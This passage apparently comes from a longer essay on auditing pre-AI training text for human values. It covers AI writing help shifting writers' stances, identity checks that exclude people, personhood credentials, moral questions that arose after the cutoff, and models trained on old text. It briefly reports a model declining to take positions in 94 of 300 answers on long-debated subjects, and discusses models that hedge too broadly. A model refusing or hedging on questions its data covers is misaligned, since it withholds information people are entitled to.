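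AI help raised apparent confidence by 18 points for writers who seemed unconfident in their own words, but by less than 3 for those who already seemed confident. Readers were also much more likely to think assisted writers were graduates and native English speakers. A developer who guessed authors' backgrounds from their style would therefore count many migrants as native speakers, and the audit would wrongly report a coverage gap. The study measured how readers saw the writers, but it did not measure whether the writers changed their minds.

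Abdulhai's team found what looks like the opposite effect. They randomly assigned 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, with or without a chatbot. Extensive chatbot use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. One likely explanation for the difference is that Röttger and colleagues gave the chatbot each writer's position, which it then sharpened, while people who ask a chatbot an open question may let its answer determine the position. Another is that participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those with no firm view may have used it most.

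### Human editors and one model's influence on many writers

People have always published writing that others helped them with. Editors cut readers' letters, interpreters choose words for people who don't speak the language, and carers write down what a person with aphasia seems to mean. Pre-AI text contains plenty of this writing, and developers keep it in their training data. A rule that accepts an interpreter's translation but rejects one by a chatbot therefore needs a justification other than the fact that the writer had help.

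A human helper can also replace the author. In facilitated communication, a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm at a keyboard. When researchers showed the two people different pictures, the typed answers named what the helper had seen. Text from such sessions would pass any test of whether a human wrote it, though the opinions in it might not be the disabled person's.

The better argument for treating chatbots differently is that many writers use the same few. Suppose each of *n* texts is off by a random amount with standard deviation *s*, and *r* is the correlation between the errors in any two texts. The standard deviation of the error in the average is then:

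*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

With 1,000 texts and *s* = 5 points, the average would typically be off by about 0.16 points if the editors were independent (*r* = 0), because their biases would mostly cancel. The error rises to about 3.5 points if *r* is 0.5 and to 5 points if every text shares the same bias. Adding more writers hardly reduces the error when they all use the same tool.

Switching between companies' models may not help much either. Röttger's team compared Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, and no two of them produced significant distortions in opposite directions. The assisted paragraphs were also more alike. The standard deviation of apparent confidence, for example, fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points.

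Abdulhai's team made the closest comparison with human revision, using 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, experts' comments on them, and the students' own revisions. The team gave the same drafts and comments to models from three companies. The students made small revisions that moved the essays' meaning in different directions, while the models made larger ones that moved it in a common direction, even when told to correct only grammar. In one grammar edit, a model changed a student's statement that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

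This evidence is limited because the researchers compared positions on a numerical map of meaning, and those positions also change with wording. The human revisers were working on their own writing, so they had every reason to keep its argument, while a newspaper editor might not. Editors are not independent of one another either, since they share house styles and often a similar education. Chatbots' influence is probably more strongly correlated than editors', but the researchers in these studies did not measure the difference.

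How much the shared influence matters depends on what the developer wants to learn. If a chatbot makes both supporters and opponents of a policy sound more extreme, a count of people on each side changes little, but a measure of their strength of feeling, certainty or anger would change a lot.

### What each remedy asks of a disabled writer

Saving the writer's notes or first draft gives the developer a record from before the chatbot changed anything. If the program saves them automatically, the writer has no extra work. But requiring a full draft takes away the benefit of the tool. Someone who types with their eyes at ten words a minute needs ten minutes to write 100 words. Notes may also contain medical details or spelling mistakes a dyslexic writer wanted to hide, so writers need to be able to delete them. Three words from a person with aphasia can be good evidence of a claim, but they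 are not very useful as an example of prose.

Asking authors to approve the finished text is an easy but weak check. Writers in Röttger's study edited the chatbot's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, although most did not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. In a second study with 669 writers, warnings about such distortions did not reliably change how often writers edited the chatbot's paragraph or preferred it. However, about half of the writers who preferred the chatbot's version said it reflected their opinion better than their own, and a developer should take that judgement seriously when the writer finds writing hard.

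A short question asked before the chatbot starts would be more useful. The care worker could answer "Should the town pay neighbours who look after old people?" by pressing one key for "yes", "no" or "not sure". Asking first matters because an assistant can shift the writer's attitude as well as the text. Aphasia can impair understanding as well as speech, so some people will need pictures, simpler sentences or more time. Also asking the opposite question shows whether someone is agreeing with everything.

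Collecting speech suits many dyslexic people, and second-language writers can speak in their first language. But it excludes people who cannot speak, and it may burden autistic adults who find writing easier than talking. Speech recognition software makes more mistakes with unusual speech, and may replace an unclear word with a likely one. Developers would have to keep the recordings to check the transcripts, but a voice can identify the speaker.

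Labels that record how much help a writer had should separate who chose the position, who supplied the reasons and who chose the words. Otherwise, the care worker's translation and a fully generated essay would get the same label. Labels should describe the help but not the reason for it, because a label such as "communication device" would disclose a disability. Writers will hide their use of AI if they expect a truthful label to get their text rejected.

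Detectors cannot yet supply these labels reliably. *HACo-Det* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detectors could find the words that language models changed when paraphrasing parts of 11,200 human texts. Methods that rely on word probabilities averaged 0.462 on a scale where 1 is perfect, barely above the 0.433 for random guessing. A trained classifier reached 0.831 for words and 0.966 for whole sentences. Even a perfect detector would show only who chose the wording. Many of the "machine" words in these texts expressed a person's claim, because the models were rephrasing what people had written.

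Changing the chatbot requires no extra work from the writer. Telling the chatbot to preserve the writer's position did not reliably help in Röttger's tests. Generating several drafts and using the one a program predicted was closest to the writer's stance cut the added extremeness from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers then preferred the chatbot's version in 49% of cases instead of 59%, so companies have little commercial reason to adopt this method.

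When a developer collects writing directly, the least burdensome set of records is the writer's answer to one question about their position, asked before the AI help begins, an automatic record of what they typed or selected, and a label that the program fills in. Web pages have none of these records. A developer who keeps AI-assisted web pages can use them as evidence of which positions people hold, but should look elsewhere for people's reasons and how strongly they feel.

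## Checking who cannot or will not prove their identity

Records of how much help a writer had do not prove that the writer is a person, because a program can answer a question about its position and type at human speed. A developer who wants to be sure can demand proof, usually in one of four forms. The writer may show an official document such as a passport, often with a selfie. A device may scan the writer's face, fingerprint or iris and check that the same person has not signed up before. In a vouching network, people already trusted by the system confirm that a newcomer is real. Or the writer may join a panel whose operator pays members to answer surveys and checks their phone numbers and bank details. Each form excludes people who cannot provide the proof and people who could but refuse.

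### People without the right papers

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification*, which uses survey data from 2024. Over half are children whose births nobody registered. At most about 400 million are adults, or roughly 7% of the world's adults.

Those adults are concentrated in a few places. In most regions nearly all adults have an ID, but in Sub-Saharan Africa only about 80% do. If writers hold IDs at the same rate as other adults, a document check gives the region's text a retention ratio of about 0.8 relative to Europe's. People who write online probably hold IDs more often than their neighbours, so the real ratio should be higher, but the writers the check excludes would tend to be poorer, rural and less educated. In Niger, the gap in ID ownership between men and women is as large as 20 percentage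 points.

A website cannot inspect a paper card, so the simplest check relies on an ID that works online. The World Bank estimates that 2.9 billion people have no access to this kind of ID. In the surveyed countries that offer one, about 32% of adults have it, from 5% in Bolivia to 81% in Turkey. A developer who accepted only these IDs could keep 16 times as large a share of Turkish writing as of Bolivian.

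Checks that accept photographs of identity cards reach more people, but AI tools can now fake a selfie of someone holding a driving licence. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that a document is stronger proof if it is hard to obtain in quantity, so a passport proves more than a library card. Checks that are harder to fool therefore exclude more people, and as fakes improve, developers will have more reason to insist on passports with chips or visits in person.

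Some people cannot get valid identity papers, or have papers that are difficult or risky to use. A refugee may be unable to renew a passport without approaching the government they fled, and a stateless person has no government to ask. An undocumented migrant may have a valid passport but be afraid to show it with a current address. A trans woman whose passport gives her old name and sex may fail an automatic comparison, or may pass only by disclosing that she is trans, which she tells few people. Adler and colleagues note that changing a name in the United States means contacting many government agencies.

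A phone can be as hard to get as a passport. According to the World Bank, about 41% of adults without an ID say they cannot buy a SIM card. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, Kaye (2015), then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, counted nearly 50 African countries that required SIM card registration or were about to. Panels that allow one account per number also miss people who share a phone, and in a family the account will usually go to the phone's owner.

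### Children and age checks

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and TikTok, to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Outlook India's *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Falls Short as Most Teens Remain Online* (2026) reports that platforms face penalties of up to A$54.6 million, while children and parents face none. Standalone messaging apps are exempt, so children who obey the rule will move from platforms that crawlers can sometimes read to private chats that crawlers cannot.

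Few children seem to have left social media so far because of Australia's teen ban. Jahangir and Scott (2026) write in *Early Lessons from Australia's Teen Social Media Ban* that platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts by mid-January. But the regulator found that children aged 10 to 15 used social media as often in March as before the ban, according to The Straits Times' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* that 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds still used social media six months after the ban began. The government now plans to double the maximum penalty.

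The immediate effect on a dataset is that children's posts remain but carry false ages. Some platforms invited children who had already given an age under 16 to "correct" it with a further check, and some of the children got back in. Programs that estimate age from a face are also unreliable near 16. If a 14-year-old passes as 18, an auditor who trusts the platform's records will count the child's posts as adult writing. Stricter enforcement would remove the posts altogether. A date cutoff already excludes this cohort, so newer text is the only source of their views.

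Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required sites to check that users are adults before showing them pornography or material that encourages suicide or self-harm. A national consultation on whether social media should also have a minimum age ran until 26 May 2026. To keep out 15-year-olds, a site also has to ask 40-year-olds for a document, a face scan or a bank card. Adults who refuse cannot join any discussion behind the check.

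### People who refuse

Kaye names journalists and their sources, lawyers, activists, artists, and people working out their religion, gender or sexuality in places hostile to them among those who rely on anonymity. Many governments restrict it. Vietnam outlawed pseudonyms in 2013 and made personal bloggers publish their names and addresses, and Russia required bloggers with 3,000 or more daily readers to identify themselves to the media regulator. Kaye recommends that states stop making identification a condition of using online services.

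Anyone who refuses a developer's identity check can still speak elsewhere, which makes the check much milder than a state ban but also makes it easy to refuse. A gay man in Uganda, where the law punishes sex between men with life imprisonment, gains almost nothing by appearing in a company's training data and could lose a great deal if the company's records leak. The same is true of a nurse who wants to describe dangerous practices at her hospital, or a Saudi who has left Islam.

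Disputes over Facebook's name policy show that an identity check can burden some people more than others even if the rule is the same for everyone. Facebook required people to use the name they went by in everyday life, and asked for evidence when another user reported a name as fake. In 2014 one person reported several hundred accounts, many belonging to drag performers in San Francisco, and Facebook suspended them. Some Native American users also lost access because their surnames looked invented. Facebook apologised, and in late 2015 it began asking people who report names for more detail and letting users explain their circumstances. The policy mostly burdened people with unusual names or with enemies, but these cases do not show how many people stopped posting.

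### What South Korea's real-name rule did to posting

A 2004 amendment to South Korea's election law, described in *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, required people to enter their national registration number before posting on election-related sites. In July 2007 the government extended the requirement to the 37 sites with more than 300,000 visitors a day, and in 2009 to 153 sites. People could still post under nicknames, but site operators knew who they were, much as a data collector would after checking an ID.

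Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, studied a political forum where people used nicknames. Of those who had posted in the month before the 2007 rule, 31.2% posted again in the month after it, compared with 37.4% a year earlier. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, the share rose over the same year from 42.6% to 53.9%. Most people who left the nickname forum had posted only once in the month before the rule, and its heaviest users were more likely to continue.

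The nickname forum did not lose participants, and its posts rose sharply over six months, probably in part because South Korea elected a president that December. Cho and Kim's figures imply that people who posted more than 15 times a month wrote about 77% of the posts, while one-time posters made up roughly two in five participants but wrote about 5%. An auditor who counted posts would therefore barely notice if the one-time posters left. Another study, *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet*, found a clear short-term fall in comments on Daum, a large portal.

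The share of posts with swear words also fell, from 5.2% to 3.7% within two months, whereas it had risen over the same months of 2006. The law was meant to make people more polite, but a dataset drawn from the forum would understate how angry they were.

The study covers two sites, and July 2006 may have been a busier month for politics than July 2007. But most large Korean sites had already collected registration numbers at sign-up, so existing users learned little from the rule. A check that required a document for the first time might deter more of them.

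In August 2012 the Constitutional Court struck the rule down as prior restraint that violated privacy and had done little to reduce libel, according to JURIST's *South Korea high court overturns real name requirement for posting online* (2012). Public institutions' message boards still require identity checks, which the court upheld five to four in a later case, according to Asia Business Daily. Pre-AI text from the big Korean sites between 2007 and 2012 therefore already lacks writing from some of the people whom identity checks deter, and an auditor should examine those years separately. Some of those people had moved to foreign services such as Twitter.

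A January 2026 bill would revive the idea in a new form by making sites show the country from which each user signs in. Lee (2026) reports in *Foreigners caught in crossfire as bill aims to unmask user nationalities* that 64% of 3,000 Koreans polled favoured showing users' nationality. Another bill would block foreigners without voting rights from commenting on political news during election periods, according to Han (2026) in *PPP, Reform Party leaders sponsor bill to verify online users' nationalities*. Chinese citizens make up more than 80% of South Korea's permanent residents, and the bills' supporters have complained particularly about Chinese influence. Chinese residents who may vote in local elections could still comment, but might choose not to if "China" appeared beside every post.

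### Why refusal does more damage than random loss

People's willingness to identify themselves often depends on the opinion the developer wants to measure. Suppose a developer invites 1,000 people in a country that punishes critics of the government, and 400 of them are critics. If a faulty sign-up page turns away 440 people at random, about 40% of the 560 who remain will still be critics. If the developer instead asks for an ID, which 20% of the critics and 80% of the others agree to show, 560 people again remain, but only 80 of them (14%) are critics. If half of those 80 hide their views because their names are on file, the data will show only 7% critics.

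Inviting more people or reweighting by age or region would not correct the 14% if critics of every age and region are equally reluctant. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". Without outside information about the 440 who refused, the true share of critics could be anywhere from 8% to 52%, even if everyone who took part answered honestly.

People with racist opinions, like dissidents, may refuse an identity check because they do not want their names attached to their views. Leaving out both groups can make a country look more tolerant and more obedient than it is. A developer may be glad to lose racist text for other reasons, but the dataset will then misrepresent what people think.

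The developer can measure the effect of an ID check by asking a random half of the invited people for an ID and asking both halves the same questions. A difference in their answers matters more than a difference in how many take part. Bots could get into the half without the check, so an interviewer who meets people but does not take their names would give a cleaner comparison.

### What personhood credentials hide

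People may be able to use cryptography to prove they are human without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues, from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations, propose "personhood credentials" for this. A government, charity or company would issue each person at most one.

To enrol, a woman convinces the issuer that she is a real person and does not already have a credential from it. Her device creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the issuer adds the public key to its list. When a website later requires proof, her device runs a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows she holds the secret key for some entry on the list without revealing which one. The device also produces a code that is the same each time she visits that site but different on every other site. The site can therefore limit her to one account, but different sites cannot link her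 visits, and the issuer does not learn which sites she uses.

Sites that accept personhood credentials would not hold their users' names, so hackers could not steal those names from the sites. Sites under the Korean rule had to know who their users were, and hackers stole personal data on millions of people from them.

But the woman still has to give some proof at enrolment, and Adler and colleagues describe three kinds. Requiring official documents excludes the same people as before. Fingerprint or iris scans reach the most people, since almost everyone has one or the other, but error rates may differ between groups and many civil liberties organisations object. Vouching suits a refugee whose friends are already members but not someone isolated, and it shows the issuer who knows whom, which would be useful to a police force.

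| Person | What the credential solves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Adult without documents | Nothing, if the issuer wants documents | Finding an issuer that accepts a scan or vouching |
| Trans woman with old papers | Websites never see her old name | Showing the papers to the issuer, perhaps at every renewal |
| 14-year-old under an age rule | Nothing, because it proves a person and not an age | Proving age separately |
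| Critic of a government | Websites have no name to hand over | The government may control who can enrol |

The issuer can record that someone has used an ID number to enrol without recording which credential that person received, but it would still know who had enrolled. In a country where few people enrol, that list could look like a list of suspects. Kaye reports that the charges against a group of Ethiopian bloggers suggested that merely training in secure communication was evidence of a crime. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile government might restrict credentials to suppress dissent, and that people may fear exposure even when the system does not reveal who they are. They recommend several issuers, but this helps a dissident only if an issuer outside the government's control will accept them.

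The credential also cannot hide identifying details in the text, so an employer could identify a whistleblower who mentions the hospital, the ward and the month. It does not show that the holder wrote the text either, since Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use their credentials to vouch for AI agents acting on their behalf.

When writers are anonymous, the auditor also doesn't know their age, language or country, which are needed to calculate retention rates. Adler and colleagues say that people could combine a personhood credential with other proofs, such as where they live, but each added detail makes a person easier to identify. "Woman, 67, speaks Fongbe, lives in Lyon" may describe one person. A developer can ask for broader categories, such as "over 65" and "speaks a West African language", but the audit then can't show whether Fongbe speakers are missing.

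## Finding moral questions that arose after the cutoff

An auditor also has to compare what people argue about now with what they argued about before the cutoff, because counting authors does not reveal a question that nobody asked until 2024.

### Three ways a question can be new

Some moral questions are new because the act they concern is new. Since 2021, biologists have grown human stem cells into structures that resemble early embryos, without using an egg or sperm. In 2023 several teams reported models that looked like embryos about two weeks old. Pre-AI text includes specialist articles about the first of these models but hardly any public opinion on them.

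Writing from before the cutoff contains decades of argument about embryos from fertility treatment. Many countries forbid researchers to grow such embryos for more than 14 days, a limit a British committee proposed in 1984. It chose 14 days because a band of cells called the primitive streak forms at about that point, after which an embryo can no longer split into twins. The limit counts days from fertilisation, which never happens in an embryo model, and some models form something like a primitive streak without going through the earlier stages. The earlier writing therefore supplies arguments relevant to embryo models, but not people's judgments of them.

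In other cases an old act becomes much easier. A sexual deepfake is a fake nude or pornographic image of a real person. In 2018 making a convincing one took technical skill and many photographs of the victim, but by 2024 pupils were making them of classmates from a single photograph. Earlier writing is enough to judge whether publishing one is wrong, because people had long condemned publishing private sexual images without consent. It is much less useful for judging someone who makes a deepfake and never shows it to anyone, which used to be close to private fantasy. Parliament outlawed sharing such images in England and Wales in 2023 and creating them only in 2025. Earlier writing also doesn't show what people think should happen to a 14-year-old who makes a deepfake.

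An old question can also change because the law around it does. In June 2022 the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* and allowed states to ban abortion. Pre-AI text has fifty years of argument about whether abortion is wrong, plus five months of reactions to the ruling. It has almost nothing on later disputes, such as whether Texas may punish a New York doctor for mailing abortion pills to a Texan, which the state tried to do in a December 2024 lawsuit. Older statements may also be poor evidence of what their authors think now. Someone who wrote in 2015 that abortion should be illegal knew that the courts would not allow a ban, and might have added exceptions if a ban had been possible.

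### Whether old principles settle new cases

People bring principles they already hold to new cases, so text about those principles is enough for some issues, such as publishing a deepfake. It can fail for others, such as embryo models. People have protected embryos because an embryo might become a child, or because the primitive streak marks the start of an individual. Both reasons apply to an ordinary embryo, so people who held different ones could agree on the 14-day limit on embryo research. An embryo model may have a streak but, as far as anyone knows, no chance of becoming a child. Those people may now disagree, and their old writing doesn't show which of them will.

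Value data is evidence of what people think, so a conclusion that a developer derives from their old writing is only a guess until someone asks them. This holds even though a defender of the claim may be right that, in ethics, each principle still has a correct application that people have not worked out yet.

Surveys offer a rough test of whether people's old views determine their views on new questions. If they do, a program trained on people's past answers should predict their answers to new questions as well as it predicts missing answers to old ones. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes an earlier system that predicted missing answers well but was less accurate on questions nobody had asked before.

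*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used language models with access to a 2025 survey to predict answers to 22 questions from the 2026 edition. The simulated answers were useful for ranking the questions, but for most questions they clustered on one or two options, while real answers were spread across the scale. One model also predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about one subject, but the actual figure was 56%. An error like this would matter for questions about embryo models, which many people have probably never heard of. The survey covered habits such as walking, though, so it is only indirect evidence about moral questions.

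### How to list the missing issues

An auditor can start by comparing the topics discussed before and after the cutoff. Both samples should come from the same newspapers, advice columns and parliamentary records, since a change of sources would look like a change in topics. A program counts how often each phrase appears per million words in, say, the two years before the cutoff and the latest two years. People then read passages containing the phrases whose frequency rose most and write down any moral questions they find.

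This method misses new questions that people discuss in familiar words. The frequency of "abortion" may barely change while the dispute moves to pills and travel, so the program should also count terms that appear near each other, such as "abortion" and "out of state". Some phrases are also older than they seem. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, listed words to detect modern text in a collection of Polish from 1800 to 1918. He had to drop the word for aeroplane and the full name of the later communist state because both appeared in print during that period. In recent text, machine-written pages can inflate the counts for a topic that few people care about.

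Public records give firmer dates. The auditor can search new laws for newly defined offences, and court decisions for statements that no earlier court has ruled on the point. In February 2024, for example, Alabama's Supreme Court decided that frozen embryos count as children under the state's wrongful-death law. Poll archives show when pollsters first asked a question. But lawmakers and pollsters record only what they notice, and many countries have few polls.

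A poll question can also be much newer than the dispute behind it. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used a Gallup question about sex before marriage that dates from 1969, long after people began to argue about it. Checking only the previous edition of a survey can also make an old question look new. Ten of the 22 "new" questions in the 2026 survey had already appeared in 2024.

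People affected by an issue can name moral questions that no law or poll has addressed yet. The auditor could interview pupils and teachers about deepfakes, and patients and doctors in states with bans about abortion. The auditor could ask, "What have you had to decide in the last three years that you would not have faced before?" A pupil might describe deciding whether to tell a friend about an image the friend has not seen. Interviews miss people who cannot safely talk, such as a patient who broke state law, and groups the auditor never thought to approach. Organised groups are easier to find, so their concerns will be overrepresented.

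The overlap between methods gives a rough estimate of how many questions they all missed. Suppose the topic comparison finds 40 questions and the interviews find 30, with 12 on both lists. The interviews caught 12 of the first 40, or 30%. If they caught the same share of all new questions, there are about 100 in total, and the two lists together contain 58. The true total is probably higher, because much-discussed questions are likely to turn up on both lists, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

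Finally, two readers search the pre-AI text for each question on the combined list and label it answered, partly answered or unanswered. Questions about AI itself go on the same list, although they need their own sources.

### What models trained only on old text show

Researchers have built language models whose training data stops a century or more ago, which makes the effects of a cutoff easier to see. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained one on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. They then gave it one-line descriptions of 2,344 historical events, each with its year, and measured how well it predicted each one.

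The measure is bits per byte, which uses the same probabilities as perplexity. A piece of text with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so an even guess between two options takes one bit. Dividing a text's total bits by its length in bytes (roughly its number of characters) makes long and short texts comparable. The 1913 model averaged 1.235 bits per byte on events up to the cutoff and 1.604 on later events, about 1.3 times as much. Over a description of 100 characters, the difference is about 37 bits, which makes the later event's description more than a hundred billion times less probable.

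Luo and colleagues list a higher ratio, 1.42, for a modern comparison model, Llama 3.1. This is weak evidence that the modern model had a sharper boundary, because each ratio uses the model's own cutoff and only 38 of the events came after Llama's, in 2023. Comparing prediction difficulty by decade is more relevant. Difficulty stayed flat for Llama and fell slightly for recent events, while for the 1913 model it rose around the cutoff. Later events are therefore harder to predict only for a model that was not trained on text about them.

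An auditor could use the same method to find missing issues, by running a model trained on pre-AI text over recent articles and listing the topics it predicts worst relative to a modern model. Some of these topics may be ones that people had argued about for years but that the dataset's sources never covered. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model on Chinese books from before 1840 and found that later events were 1.38 times as hard to predict as earlier ones, relative to a modern model. But the relative difficulty rose gradually from the 1770s, with no jump in 1840. Liu links the early rise to the court chronicles, which ended in 1820 and made up most of the recent material.

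A clean cutoff is also hard to enforce. The 1913 model contained information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because its makers had dated a congressional journal to 1789, the year the series began. Luo and colleagues add that later social values may have leaked in, which would be harder to detect than a date.

Yakura and colleagues used a similar model in a randomised experiment with 240 adults in Britain and the United States. Half talked with talkie, which was trained on English text published before 1931, and half with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Participants tried to guess how their model would complete sentences, including one about a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can support the household. Before and after this task, they rated from 1 to 7 how much people value being kind, honest, nice and good today, and how much people valued these a century ago.

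At the start, both groups rated people a century ago higher than people today. After talking with talkie, participants lowered their average rating of those people a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66, and the gap between past and present disappeared. The gap hardly changed in the GPT-5.5 group. The difference between the groups was 0.79 points, with a margin of error of about 0.35. However, the researchers took the second measurement within minutes, and participants knew which kind of model they had. Many asked talkie about women, race and homosexuality, topics on which they expected old views to shock them, and this may have lowered their opinion of the past more generally.

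The experiment measures how a conversation with such a model affects people today. Yakura and colleagues warn that it does not establish what people in 1930 believed, because the surviving record over-represents people who could write and get published. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models can answer as, for example, an American fashion writer of the 1870s, adds that modelling texts may not be the same as modelling the minds behind them. On eight questions for which old Gallup polls exist, talkie sided with the majority on five, hardly better than chance, although the polls were all taken after its cutoff.

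In the talkie conversations, participants often pointed out that the model endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups harshly, which also bears on the claim that principles settle cases. Talkie's verdict differed from GPT-5.5's on 10 of the study's 12 moral questions, but the researchers chose contested questions, so the two models would probably agree more often on a typical list.

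Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) used a current Claude model to judge talkie's replies during conversational training, so some of its behaviour may reflect modern influence.

### Why a model answers questions its data never covered

A language model produces a likely continuation for any prompt, even on a subject it has never read about. Given the start of a sentence about the "fire-wheel carriage", a later Chinese term for the train, Liu's pre-1840 model wrote that the carriage got its name because it has the force of fire. This explanation is fluent but comes entirely from the words in the prompt.

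In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model signals such gaps. They trained one on Classical Chinese and gave it real and invented historical events. Its perplexity was 2.39 times as high for the invented ones, so it distinguished them internally, but its wording didn't reflect this. Phrases such as "this foolish minister does not know" appeared in 8.3% of answers to familiar questions and 3.5% of answers to unfamiliar ones. In the old texts, officials used such phrases out of politeness before giving a confident answer. The size of the difference in rates is uncertain because it comes from snapshots of a single training run, but none of the eight models in the study, including English and Japanese ones, expressed doubt when it should have. Chen and colleagues conclude that models need explicit training to say "I don't know".

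The tests used facts, and new moral questions may be harder to detect by perplexity. Every word in "Should Texas punish a doctor in New York?" is familiar, so the question may have low perplexity even if the model's value data contains no opinions on it.

When a language model's training data doesn't cover a question, its answer can come from several sources, including the nearest older topic. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared three language models with simple programs that predicted people's answers from how similar the questions were in meaning. On one of two surveys about automated vehicles, the simple programs did as well as the models when a fifth of the answers were known. If a language model works in much the same way, its answers about embryo models may be the ones it would give about embryos.

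A model's opinions can also come from a habit of agreeing. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found that on half the questions tested, the models agreed with the survey's claim whatever kind of person they were imitating. If a developer restricts only the value data, the model will probably also pick up opinions from the rest of its training, including the later web pages that taught it what a deepfake is and the example answers used in tuning.

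### How to mark an issue as uncovered

The builder can keep a list of questions alongside the dataset. Each entry should be a specific question, because the data may cover some questions within a topic but not others.

| Question | Status in pre-AI text | What the model may report |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong to post a sexual deepfake of a classmate? | Answered | The common view and people's reasons |
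| Is it wrong to make one and never share it? | Partly answered | Earlier arguments, with a note that they predate cheap tools |
| Should the 14-day limit apply to embryo models? | Unanswered | Arguments about embryos, with no claim about what most people think |
| May a state punish a doctor elsewhere for posting abortion pills? | Unanswered | The legal dispute, with no claim about public opinion |

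Each entry also needs the date of the last check, the number of separate authors whose writing supports the status, and the groups and countries they come from. Ten thousand posts by American lawyers would not justify marking the last question as answered for patients. The status can change when the builder obtains new evidence.

The register affects the model's behaviour only if the builder trains the model to use it. Training examples can pair uncovered questions with replies in which the model gives the relevant older arguments and says that its data contains no evidence of current opinion. The builder should write these replies rather than leave them to raters, because research cited by Chen and colleagues found that the preference ratings used in training are biased against hedged answers. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment with 404 people in which "I'm not sure, but..." made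 users less likely to agree with a system and more accurate at their task. The impersonal "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant.

A model's existing reluctance to take sides is not a reliable way to identify moral questions that arose after the cutoff. In trial runs for the talkie experiment, GPT-5.5 declined to take a position in 94 of 300 answers, on subjects such as the death penalty that people have written about for centuries. Its refusals seem to depend more on how controversial a subject is than on whether data about it is missing.

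To test the marks, the builder can train the model on half of the uncovered questions, then try it on reworded versions of the other half and an equal number of covered questions. Suppose the model flags 90 of 100 uncovered questions as missing from its training data, but also flags 40 of 100 covered ones. It has then learned to hedge too broadly on moral questions, and its answers to those 40 leave out the views of people who wrote about them before the cutoff.

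## Finding what people think about AI itself

People wrote about artificial minds for a century before the cutoff, so an auditor who searches pre-AI text for views on AI will find plenty. But very few of the writers had talked with a machine that could hold a conversation.

### What pre-AI text contains

Much pre-AI writing about AI is science fiction. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, introduced the word "robot" and has its robots wipe out almost all of humanity. In the 2013 film *Her*, a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system. These stories show what audiences found believable, but plots need conflict, so a story about a murderous computer is weak evidence that its author expected one.

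Academics argued about what people owe to robots. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson wrote in 2010 that people should treat robots as tools, and the philosopher David Gunkel published the book *Robot Rights* in 2018. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva in 2014, and many AI researchers signed an open letter against such weapons a year later. Pre-AI text is a fairly good source of opinions on these weapons, because people can judge whether a machine should choose whom to kill without having used one.

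The largest collection of ordinary people's judgements comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. It showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups the car should kill. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that people in 233 countries and territories had made about 40 million such choices. Visitors tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly East Asian and Muslim countries. Visitors chose to take part, and those who gave their details were mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. They were also judging how a machine should distribute harm among people, so their choices are weak evidence of how people want to live with machines.

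Before the cutoff, the public could talk mostly to voice assistants such as Siri and a few companion apps. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found that even in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, only 29% of a representative sample of American adults said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI. Some may have forgotten Siri, but surely only a minority of the people who wrote about AI before 2022 had talked with one either. The main exceptions are users of Replika, a companion app from 2017, and Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in June 2022 that the company's chatbot was sentient, meaning able to have feelings.

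### Questions that became practical

| Question | Nearest writing before the cutoff | What people now have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Is it good to rely on a chatbot for company? | *Her*; posts by Replika users | Whether to let a lonely parent or a child confide in one |
| May a family simulate a dead relative? | A 2021 newspaper story about a man who simulated his dead fiancée | Whether a court should hear a simulated victim, as one in Arizona did in 2025 |
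| Who deserves credit for AI-made work? | Arguments over an AI-generated picture that won an art prize in August 2022 | Whether a student or novelist must disclose a chatbot's help |
| What may an AI agent do without permission? | Stories about disobedient robots; debates on automated trading | How much a program may spend, send or delete, and who pays for its mistakes |
| Can people wrong an AI system? | Robot-rights scholarship; reactions to Lemoine | Whether a company may delete a system that some users believe can suffer |
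| Is development too fast? | Warnings about future systems | Whether governments should slow it now |

A register of uncovered issues would list most of these questions as partly answered. Pre-AI text contains arguments on all six but almost no testimony from people who had faced the decision.

### American opinion since 2021

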